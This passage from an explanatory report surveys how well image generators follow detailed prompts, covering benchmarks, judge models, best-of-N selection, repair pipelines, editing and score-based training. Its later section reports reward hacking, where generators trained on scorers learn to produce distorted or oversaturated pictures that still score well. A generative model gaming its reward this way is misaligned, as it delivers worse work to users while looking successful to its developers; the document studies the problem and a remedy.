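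Longer prompts can also make each constraint harder to satisfy, which lowers the strict score. For Gemini's pictures from prompts with three to six constraints, the formula predicts 95 correct out of 200, and people accepted 97. For prompts with seven to ten, it predicts 48 out of 200, but people accepted only 27. At ten constraints, they accepted two out of 50. If errors were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 72% per constraint, down from about 83% in prompts with three.

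The earlier estimate that 70% of posters would be correct assumed that systems meet each of the eight constraints 95.6% of the time. If that rate were about ten points lower, at 85.3%, only 28% of posters would be correct. In GenEval 2, Gemini and Qwen-Image each got 20% of the eight-constraint prompts right when the prompts were not rewritten. Newer generators are probably better.

### Long requests from real users

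*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 310 prompts from January to March 2026, taken from a public leaderboard where people submit a request, compare the resulting pictures and vote. The selection favoured long, detailed prompts, and those chosen average about 430 words. One is for a full-length portrait of a young woman with two pupils in each eye, a particular tattoo on her right collarbone, a silver cross in her left ear, and rings in her lip and nose, among many other details.

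A language model turned each prompt into about 30 yes-or-no questions, and a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered them from the picture. As in Davidsonian Scene Graph, a missing object automatically fails every question that depends on it. The score is the average share of questions answered "yes", so it isn't a strict score. The public rank and rating in this table come from the leaderboard's votes:

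| System | Arena-T2I Hard | Public rank | Public rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.855 | 3 | 1244 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 8 | 1170 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 4 | 1242 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 29 | 1109 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 21 | 1132 |
| Nano Banana | 0.768 | 14 | 1152 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 27 | 1115 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 17 | 1148 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 22 | 1130 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 15 | 1151 |
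| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 42 | 1049 |

On DPG-Bench, an older test with prompts of about 70 words, the same systems scored between 0.894 and 0.970 with the same judge. The longer requests therefore reveal differences between systems that scored almost equally on DPG-Bench.

The paper doesn't report how many pictures satisfied every question. If Nano Banana Pro's errors were independent, about 1% of its pictures for a 30-question prompt would do so (0.855³⁰). The real share is probably higher, because dependent questions fail together. Even so, its portrait of the woman failed about 17 of 74 questions.

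Commercial design is the category most relevant to a shop poster. Scores there ranged from 0.450 for Ideogram 3 to 0.855 for Grok Imagine, and it was the worst category for four of the eleven systems. Cartoons were the worst category for only two systems in the paper's own figures, although the paper describes them as the hardest for nearly every system. Scores on prompts mainly about lettering ranged from 0.471 for HunyuanImage 3.0 to 0.906 for Nano Banana Pro. These comparisons are rough because there were only 30 prompts for commercial design and 21 for lettering.

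To check the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, a person answered 1,810 questions about 100 pictures, and their answers matched 93.0% of the time. At that rate, the judge would give about two wrong answers per picture on Arena-T2I Hard, while Nano Banana Pro failed four or five questions per picture on average. The judge's accuracy could also differ on the benchmark, because the 100 pictures came from an older generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

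The absolute scores also depend on which model writes the questions. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead of Gemini 3 Pro, every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09. No system moved more than one place in the ranking, though Grok Imagine passed Nano Banana Pro, 0.803 to 0.802. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any single score, and the top two systems are effectively tied.

### Faithfulness and popularity

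Recraft V4 ranked 29th in the public vote but fourth of eleven on Arena-T2I Hard. HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th in the vote but tenth on the test. Ban and colleagues conclude that a system's rank in the public vote is a weak guide to how faithfully it follows requests, and that people sometimes value an image's looks over its details.

But ranks exaggerate the disagreement. Leaderboards of this kind usually convert a difference in ratings into an expected share of wins:

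P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If this one uses the same scale, voters would choose Recraft V4 over HunyuanImage 3.0 about 44% of the time, so their preference for HunyuanImage is slight. The rank correlation between the two orderings of the eleven systems, calculated from the table, is about 0.64. Popular systems tend to be more faithful, with a few large exceptions.

The votes and the test also cover different prompts. The median length is about 400 characters for ordinary requests on the leaderboard and about 1,700 for those in Arena-T2I Hard. A system could be good at short requests, which make up most of the vote, but miss details in long ones. The comparison doesn't show whether this explains the difference or whether voters prefer attractive pictures.

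*DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks twelve open generators separately on faithfulness to the prompt, technical quality and beauty, using newly generated prompts that developers can't have tuned their models for. FLUX.2-klein-9B came first for faithfulness but ninth for beauty, while FLUX.1-Krea-dev came fourth for faithfulness and first for beauty. LongCat-Image was in the top three on all three measures, so a generator doesn't have to give up faithfulness for beauty. However, AI models made all of these judgments, and people might disagree about what is beautiful.

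Voters may also be right to value more than literal compliance. On the leaderboard, voters write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted but didn't say, which a checklist can't measure. A bakery owner who forgets to mention that the lettering must be readable from across the street can still vote for the picture with larger letters, even if its pears are slightly too green.

In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that professional creators need originality, a coherent style and a believable world as well as a picture that matches the prompt. They developed their test with artists and trained its judge on ratings from 80 art-school graduates. Of the 18 models tested, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored highest on all five measures, including faithfulness, aesthetics and creativity. The team works for Alibaba, which makes some of the tested models, but Alibaba's best model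 came fifth.

A vote still has two serious weaknesses as evidence that a system follows a request. It shows which of two pictures someone prefers, but both could be unusable. Voters can also miss small errors. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *WeGenBench* that people comparing pictures in pairs are easily swayed at first glance by a strong style. Someone trying out a leaderboard also has little reason to check every letter, unlike someone about to print 50 posters.

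### Prompts that generators find hardest

Of the three tests, GenOlympiad, from October 2026, includes the newest image generators. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 propose about 1,600 tasks, using examples written by people. They tried candidates on five generators and dropped those that too many of them could do. The remaining 801 prompts average 199 words and cover nine skills.

Each picture must first pass some easy questions, such as whether it shows many dice at all, and it scores zero if it fails any of them. The hard questions, about two per prompt, then decide the strict score. Many of these are answered in steps rather than directly by the judge model. For example, one prompt describes a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. The grading system draws a line along the needle and an outline around the sun, has a model check that both are in the right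 place, and then uses an ordinary program to test whether they meet.

These are the strict scores for the three best image generators and for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that drew its pictures by writing code:

| Skill | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 5.0 Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the picture | 41.5% | 19.0% | 30.4% | 65.4% |
| Hidden calculation | 38.1% | 20.8% | 6.5% | 58.4% |
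| Instructions against common sense | 27.8% | 24.1% | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| Symbols, such as circuits and sheet music | 25.6% | 18.9% | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Consistency across the picture | 24.4% | 13.7% | 9.8% | 30.0% |
| Quantity and precision | 17.1% | 10.4% | 13.2% | 40.8% |
| Physical consistency | 13.1% | 13.8% | 8.1% | 25.6% |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 11.2% | 9.9% | 18.4% | 26.7% |
| World knowledge | 10.5% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 27.5% |
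| All nine skills | 23.9% | 15.1% | 14.9% | 40.5% |

Nano Banana Pro is clearly the best image generator overall, but GPT-Image-2.5 does better on spatial reasoning. Partial credit raises all the generators' scores considerably. When each hard question earns some of the marks, Nano Banana Pro's score rises from 23.9 to 40.0 and GPT-Image-2.5's from 14.9 to 29.6.

OpenAI's image models have improved with each release on this test, from 5.2% for GPT-Image-1 to 6.0%, 10.2% and 14.9% for the next three. But Hu and colleagues used GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2 to filter the prompts, which they acknowledge may have lowered those models' scores. Part of the last increase could therefore come from the filter. So could part of Nano Banana Pro's lead over Nano Banana 2, which scored 12.4%, because Nano Banana 2 was one of the five filtering models and Nano Banana Pro was not. None of the three tests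 includes OpenAI's current model, Images 2.6.

The automatic scoring agreed with the majority of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 hard questions that needed the extra lines and boxes, agreement was 91.5% with them and 68.4% when the judge model was given only the picture. The scoring rejected 13 of the 187 answers that people accepted and accepted 4 of the 178 that people rejected, so the strict scores are probably a little too low.

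Sometimes the grading system can't locate what it has to check, for example because objects are too small or overlap. If several attempts fail, it withholds the task, which removes it from that generator's score. This avoids guessing, but it means generators aren't scored on exactly the same prompts. If a generator passes 105 of 701 graded tasks and the system withholds another 100, its score is 15.0%. It would be 13.1% if the withheld pictures were all wrong.

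The system withheld more tasks for the generators that scored worse, with a rank correlation of −0.92 between score and tasks withheld. If many of the withheld pictures were unreadable because the generator drew them badly, the weaker generators' scores are too high and the real gaps are wider. But some of those pictures may have been correct, since an object can be hard to locate because another one is in front of it.

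### Drawing with code

In this test, GPT-6 Astra wrote a web page with a program that draws the picture, instead of using an image generator. A program can repeat a shape exactly 35 times, place each copy at exact coordinates and set a title in an ordinary font. This avoids having to turn a number word into an arrangement, and it explains why a language model can beat specialised image generators at quantities and lettering.

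But much of the advantage seems to come from reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5% when it drew with code, not far above the 33.0% it scored when it rewrote prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. The two methods were almost equal on lettering, at 62.5% and 62.2%. Code made the biggest difference in spatial reasoning, where the model scored 28.2% with code and 12.5% with rewritten prompts. The coding models also had internet access, which may have helped with questions about the world.

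Code is poorly suited to making pictures that look like photographs. When GPT-4.1 rated the pictures' appearance from 0 to 10, Astra, which draws with code, scored 4.61, below Nano Banana Pro (5.08) and GPT-Image-2.5 (5.51) but almost the same as Seedream 5.0 Pro (4.62). By this model's ratings, then, drawings made with code aren't always noticeably less attractive. For the bakery poster, code could spell "Flour and Salt" correctly and put it exactly at the top, but realistic pears would be much harder. A designer could generate the picture without lettering and add the title with a program.

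### The same prompts a second time

Testing one picture per prompt can't show whether a system would succeed again. Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 on GenOlympiad twice, and its strict score was 14.9% the first time and 14.2% the second. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-Image-2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, so those two are effectively tied. Scores for individual skills changed more, with symbols falling seven points and world knowledge rising almost five.

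The average can stay steady even if different prompts succeed in each run. If every prompt had the same 14.5% chance of success, only about one in seven of the first run's successes would be repeated in the second. But 702 tasks got the same score in both runs. If the system could grade all of those, at least half of the prompts that succeeded the first time must have succeeded again, so success depends much more on the prompt than on luck.

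This limits how much a person can gain by repeating the same request. If every attempt had an independent 14.5% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one correct picture 54% of the time (1 − 0.855⁵). The real figure is lower when some prompts almost always fail, and rewording the request or changing the method is then more likely to help than trying again. Two runs of one generator are too few to estimate how much lower the figure is, and they don't show whether easier prompts behave the same way.

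### From hard prompts to ordinary requests

Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9% on GenOlympiad, but it could satisfy a larger share of what people ask for, since Hu and colleagues say their scores don't represent performance on easy prompts. As a hypothetical example, if one request in ten is hard, a generator that succeeds on 90% of ordinary requests and 15% of hard ones would satisfy 82.5% of all requests but score only 15% on a test made up of hard ones.

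Hard prompts are more useful for finding out what goes wrong. The best image generators still fail on exact quantities, spatial relations and hidden calculations, so the result is worth checking carefully when a request depends on one of these. Hard prompts also let a test distinguish the leading systems after easier tests, such as the original GenEval, no longer can.

The poster falls between these extremes. Its request has 28 words, close to the median of 27 for English prompts for general pictures in WeGenBench, whose mix of subjects is based on real use. But length is a poor measure of difficulty. WeGenBench puts prompts that require a generator to understand a negation in the hardest of its five levels, so "no flowers in it" could alone put the poster there. About 20% of its English prompts involve a negation, although the team deliberately included more difficult prompts than usual.

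People are also unlikely to speak requests as long as those in Arena-T2I Hard. At 150 words a minute, a 430-word prompt would take almost three minutes to dictate, and a recogniser with a 5% word error rate would make about 21 errors. GenEval 2's prompts are closer to what someone might say to a phone, but their random combinations are stranger than most real requests.

The missing figure is the strict score of a current commercial system on a random sample of ordinary requests. Ban and colleagues already have a suitable set of 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from the filtered leaderboard requests. They used it to compare ways of training two open generators, judging pictures in pairs. Their results therefore show which version is better, but not how often any version satisfies the whole request.

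## Checking and correcting the picture

Someone who gets a faulty poster with three pears can ask for several pictures and keep the best one, let software check and repair the picture, or tell the system what is wrong. Developers can also train the generator to get the first picture right more often. The experiments described here all used typed prompts or instructions, so their results don't include speech recognition errors.

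### Choosing from several pictures

Suppose a generator gets a prompt right 36% of the time, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did on GenEval 2's prompts with six constraints. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four pictures is right is

1 − 0.64⁴ ≈ 0.83

This also assumes that every prompt is equally hard. If half of the prompts succeed 66% of the time and the other half 6%, the average is still 36%, but the chance that at least one of four pictures is right is 99% for the easier prompts and 22% for the harder ones, or about 60% overall.

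Real prompts differ in much the same way. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 new prompts written in the style of GenEval. When a prompt specified a position, such as one object left of another, a person who looked through eight pictures found a correct one only 52% of the time. On the other four-fifths of the prompts, looking through three pictures worked about as well as taking one picture from a version of the model trained on GenEval's score. The poster specifies a position, so extra attempts may help it less than the 83% suggests.

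The calculation also assumes that someone recognises the right picture. A person can usually do this at a glance, although a misspelt word is easy to miss. An app that returns only one picture needs a judge model to choose it, and the judge can reject a right picture or accept a wrong one. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, give a formula for a system that makes one picture at a time and returns the first one the judge accepts. Let q be the chance that a picture is right, τ₁ the chance that the judge accepts a right picture, and τ₀ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt produces a right picture that the judge accepts with probability a = qτ₁, and any accepted picture with probability s = qτ₁ + (1 − q)τ₀. With at most R attempts,

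P(right) = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^R) + (1 − s)^R · β

where β is the chance that the system still returns a right picture after the judge has rejected all R.

If q = 0.36 and a hypothetical judge accepts 85% of right pictures and 15% of wrong ones, four attempts give a right picture about 68% of the time, compared with 83% for a perfect judge. This assumes the system picks at random when the judge rejects everything. Unlimited attempts would raise the rate only to 76%, because the judge sometimes accepts a wrong picture before a right one appears. Raising it further would require a better judge or a better generator.

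A judge can also fail by giving several candidates the same score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), which is about written answers, gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the top score, the system has to choose at random and gets an average quality of 0.74. The same judge could still do well in an ordinary test that mixes easy and hard prompts, as long as it scores answers to the easy prompts higher.

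The judge is less reliable on longer prompts. On GenEval, Xu and colleagues raised the score of the generator FLUX.1-schnell from 66.5% to 81.8% by retrying up to five times, averaging 2.3 pictures per request. On GenEval 2, the same method raised another generator's Soft-TIFA geometric mean only from 30.4 to 34.6. The judge, which its developers had trained for GenEval, rarely accepted pictures made from the longer prompts. When GenEval 2's own scoring method picked the best of five pictures, the score rose to 48.7. That figure is an upper limit, because the same method chose and scored the pictures, but it suggests that the judge missed many of the better ones.

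### Checking each constraint and repairing failures

Choosing among finished pictures means discarding a poster that has only one fault. EPIC, the system by Mun and colleagues, tries to repair such pictures. A language model first turns the prompt into a fixed list of constraints and writes up to eight rewordings of the prompt. The generator then makes a picture from one of the rewordings, and separate tools check it against the constraints.

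For the poster, an object detector would count the pears and outline both the pears and the vase, so that a program could compare their positions. Another model would compare crops of the pears and the vase with the colours in the prompt, and a vision-language model would read the title. EPIC marks each constraint as satisfied, uncertain or violated. It accepts the picture if every constraint is satisfied, although a language model can overrule some repeated failures, such as a colour that the tools keep rejecting.

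If the picture fails, EPIC either edits it or starts again. It would try to edit out a third pear, but it would usually make a new picture if the pears were on the wrong side of the vase, because moving them means changing the layout. It corrects counts before colours so that it doesn't recolour a pear and then remove it. None of its four kinds of edit changes lettering, so a misspelt title would also lead to a new picture, in which the pears could go wrong again. EPIC stops when a picture passes. If none has passed after 32 runs of the image model, it returns the best one so far.

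Mun and colleagues compared EPIC with other methods on GenEval 2. All of them used the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B, except for one comparison with a larger model, FLUX.2-dev. The scores are Soft-TIFA geometric means:

| Method | Score | Runs of the image model | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 34.2 | 1 | 4.3 s |
| One picture from FLUX.2-dev | 42.1 | 1 | 66.1 s |
| Best of 32, chosen by a judge model | 41.6 | 32 | 153.1 s |
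| T2I-Copilot | 36.6 | 1.2 | 127.3 s |
| RAISE, which revises its checklist after each attempt | 52.2 | 19.8 | 718.4 s |
| EPIC | 71.5 | 13.6 | 175.6 s |

EPIC raised scores five times as much as choosing the best of 32 pictures did, in about the same time. T2I-Copilot's checker usually approved the first picture, so the system seldom made another and its scores rose little. These scores tend to be higher than the share of pictures that are completely right.

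Most of EPIC's gain comes from counting. The share of correct counts rose from 57.6% to 85.0%, while correct positions rose from 75.1% to 81.1% and correct actions only from 37.6% to 41.6%. The rewordings also matter a great deal, since the score fell to 59.7 without them. It fell to 63.7 when a vision-language model replaced the specialised tools for all checking. When EPIC chose at random what to repair and how, it still scored 65.9, so its choice between editing and starting again explains only a small part of the improvement.

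Three minutes is a long wait for someone talking to a phone, and some of it may be unnecessary because EPIC keeps working on many pictures that may already be right. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed 1,000 of the checks and agreed with 91.7% of those in which EPIC had marked a constraint as satisfied. However, EPIC had recognised only 61.8% of the constraints that GPT-5.6 Sol considered satisfied.

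The large gain may not carry over to ordinary wording. On 600 prompts in natural language, EPIC satisfied 83.3% of the requirements, compared with 81.1% for a single picture, a difference that could be due to chance. In a blind test on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, people showed no clear preference between EPIC's pictures and those from any of the four other methods, in either faithfulness or visual quality. This may be partly because ordinary prompts are harder to turn into a list. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the list complete for 97.6% of GenEval 2's prompts but only 73.5% of DrawBench's.

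Checking an image against a fixed list also enforces any mistake made before the list was written. If the speech recogniser writes "Flower and Salt" for a bakery called "Flour and Salt", EPIC will reject a poster with the correct name and keep trying until the poster has the misspelled one.

### Asking for changes

The person who wants the picture can catch errors that no check against the prompt would find, including wishes they never mentioned. But an edit has to fix the fault and leave everything else alone. Suppose an edit fixes the title 90% of the time and preserves each of the poster's seven other constraints 98% of the time. If these chances are independent, the whole poster is right after the edit

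0.90 × 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.78

or 78% of the time. After five edits, the chance that all seven other constraints have survived every one would be only 0.98³⁵, or 49%. A user can avoid some of this damage by going back to an earlier version when an edit spoils something.

OpenAI says Images 2.5 is better at changing only what the user asks for and at keeping earlier changes when the user makes later ones. Its launch page gives no test figures for either claim.

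An independent test of other models suggests that preserving the rest of a picture is difficult. *Omni IIE Bench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight editing models on single typed instructions and on 260 typed dialogues. The dialogues average 4.35 edits, with up to 16 in one dialogue, and alternate between changing a property of an object and replacing the object. The team compared each result with a reference picture, separately inside and outside the area the instruction was meant to change.

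All eight models did worse outside that area in the dialogues than with single instructions. Step1X's visual difference score, where 0 means identical, rose from 0.259 to 0.344, and Qwen-Image-Edit's rose from 0.327 to 0.390. Yet seven of the eight scored higher for following instructions in the dialogues. Unwanted changes may have built up gradually over the dialogues, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the dialogues and single instructions use different pictures. Google's Nano Banana also made the reference pictures, so a model could lose marks for harmless differences from them. The test includes no OpenAI model, so it can't confirm the claims for Images 2.5.

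Spoken edits can be ambiguous. "Make the other one smaller" makes sense only if the conversation has already singled out one of two things. If the user has just asked for a change to the pear on the left, "the other one" is probably the one on the right. If the last change was to the vase, the phrase could mean either pear, and the system has to ask or guess. Images 2.5 lets people place comments on a picture, which avoids the problem for anyone who can touch the screen. Someone using only their voice can say "the pear nearest the vase" instead.

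A misheard correction can also spoil something that was already right. If the recogniser turns "make the left pear smaller" into "make the left pair smaller", the system may shrink both pears. A correction like "It should say flour, not flower" is worse, because the recogniser could swap the two homophones.

A system could prevent some of these errors by reading the request back before it draws. Unlike a clarifying question, which the system asks only when it detects a doubt, a read-back gives the speaker a chance to catch mistakes that the system hasn't noticed. In the invented example from the beginning, the words and their interpretation are both right 85.5% of the time, the generator succeeds 70% of the time, and about 60% of posters come out right. If a read-back let the speaker fix four-fifths of the errors in the request, the figures would be

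(0.855 + 0.8 × 0.145) × 0.70 ≈ 0.68

The result can't exceed 70% unless the picture itself also gets checked or the generator improves.

Reading the request aloud wouldn't reveal "Flower" in the title, so the system needs to show the title on a screen or spell it out. Reading back the prompt instead of the transcript would also reveal anything added in rewriting. A full read-back of the 28-word poster request would take about 11 seconds at 150 words a minute, and a rewritten prompt could take much longer, so a short summary may be more practical.

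### Training the generator on scores

In reinforcement learning, the generator makes several pictures for each prompt and a program scores them. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like those that scored above the group's average. A common method measures how far above average a picture is with

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the picture's score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores in its group.

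Training takes a lot of computing, but it adds none to each later picture. Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that other researchers had trained on GenEval's score. With a perfect judge choosing the best picture, the original model needed about eight pictures to match one from the trained version. With a real judge choosing among 16 pictures, the original was still 5.5 percentage points behind in one check by people and 6.5 in another. On prompts that specify a position, a single picture from the trained version was right for 92% of prompts, while a person found a correct picture among eight from the original for 52%.

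The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original failed in all 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts per prompt, the original still solved only half of them. Choosing from 16 pictures takes about 16 times as much computing per request as making one, so Bhatnagar estimates that a company that spends 1,000 hours of graphics-processor time on training would save that much time after about 134,000 requests. The test prompts follow GenEval's templates, which the model was trained on, so its advantage could be smaller on requests in people's own words.

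The result of training a generator to raise a score depends on what the score rewards. Ban and colleagues, whose Arena-T2I Hard benchmark tests long requests, also trained generators on 10,000 ordinary prompts from the same leaderboard. They first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise its score on HPSv3, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. After 1,000 training steps, the HPSv3 score had risen by 33%, but faithfulness, measured by a checklist of questions, had fallen by about 14%. HPSv3 was trained on human choices based on both the prompt and the picture's appearance, so training on a score can reduce faithfulness even when the score is meant to include it.

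Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 8% on the same model and didn't improve predicted preference. For another generator, FLUX.1-dev, the team therefore combined the checklist with PickScore, an older preference score. Adding two raw scores can let one of them dominate. If the checklist scores in a group vary by 0.05 and the preference scores by 2, for example, the sum depends almost entirely on preference. The team avoided this by rescaling each score separately before adding them:

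A = w₁ · (r₁ − μ₁) / σ₁ + w₂ · (r₂ − μ₂) / σ₂

With equal weights w₁ and w₂, the combined training raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. The checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

The improvement was smaller when people judged the pictures. In 1,899 comparisons, all with versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they chose the model with combined training over its rivals 64.1% of the time. They chose it over the untrained model 55.9% of the time. A company that trained only on preference scores could see those scores rise sharply while the model became worse at following requests.

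### When generators exploit the score

A generator can also learn to get high scores for bad pictures, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Janus-Pro on several scores, separately and in combination. When they used HPS, an earlier relative of HPSv3, the colours became unnaturally bright and the pictures matched their prompts less well. When they used an object detector or a model trained to check whether pictures match their prompts, the scenes became simpler and less attractive.

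All of the trained versions produced distorted objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training didn't discourage this, the team collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one normal and one distorted picture for the same prompt, and checked which picture each scorer preferred:

| Scorer | Preferred the normal picture | Tie | Preferred the distorted picture |
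|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance. The object detector usually gave both pictures the same score, perhaps because it could still recognise a badly bent racket. These flaws would also affect a system that makes several pictures and keeps the highest-scoring one, since each extra picture is another chance to produce a bad one that scores well.

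The last scorer in the table, ArtifactReward, is the team's partial remedy. The team prompts a vision-language model to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic distortions, and used about 200 labelled pictures to refine the prompt's wording. Adding this score to HPS during training raised the realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the beauty score from 0.61 to 0.55. GPT-4o gave both scores, so these results also depend on a judge model.

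A score can show that a picture is wrong but not what is wrong with it. Some developers therefore have a critic, usually a vision-language model, look at each failed picture and write a better prompt, then train the generator to respond to the original prompt as it would to the new one. The generator can also learn whatever else the critic added. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, give the example of a picture with three monkeys for the prompt "four brown monkeys". The critic's new prompt corrected the number but also put the monkeys on a mossy log in sunset light. Across the team's experiments, the critic added an unrequested setting or lighting in 59–74% of its revisions. When the team told the critic to favour sunsets, generators trained with two existing methods put sunset light in more than 82% of test pictures.

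Their own method compares two prompts that differ only in the error, such as "four brown monkeys on a mossy log" and "three brown monkeys on a mossy log". If v is the direction in which the generator changes the unfinished picture at a given step, the training target is

v(original prompt) + k · [v(four monkeys on a log) − v(three monkeys on a log)]

where k sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting one prompt's direction from the other's largely cancels the log and leaves the difference in number. On GenEval 2 prompts that the team had kept out of training, this raised the Soft-TIFA geometric mean by 11.4 points for Qwen-Image-2512, 11.1 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 1.9 for a small version of FLUX.2, while sunsets stayed about as rare as before training.
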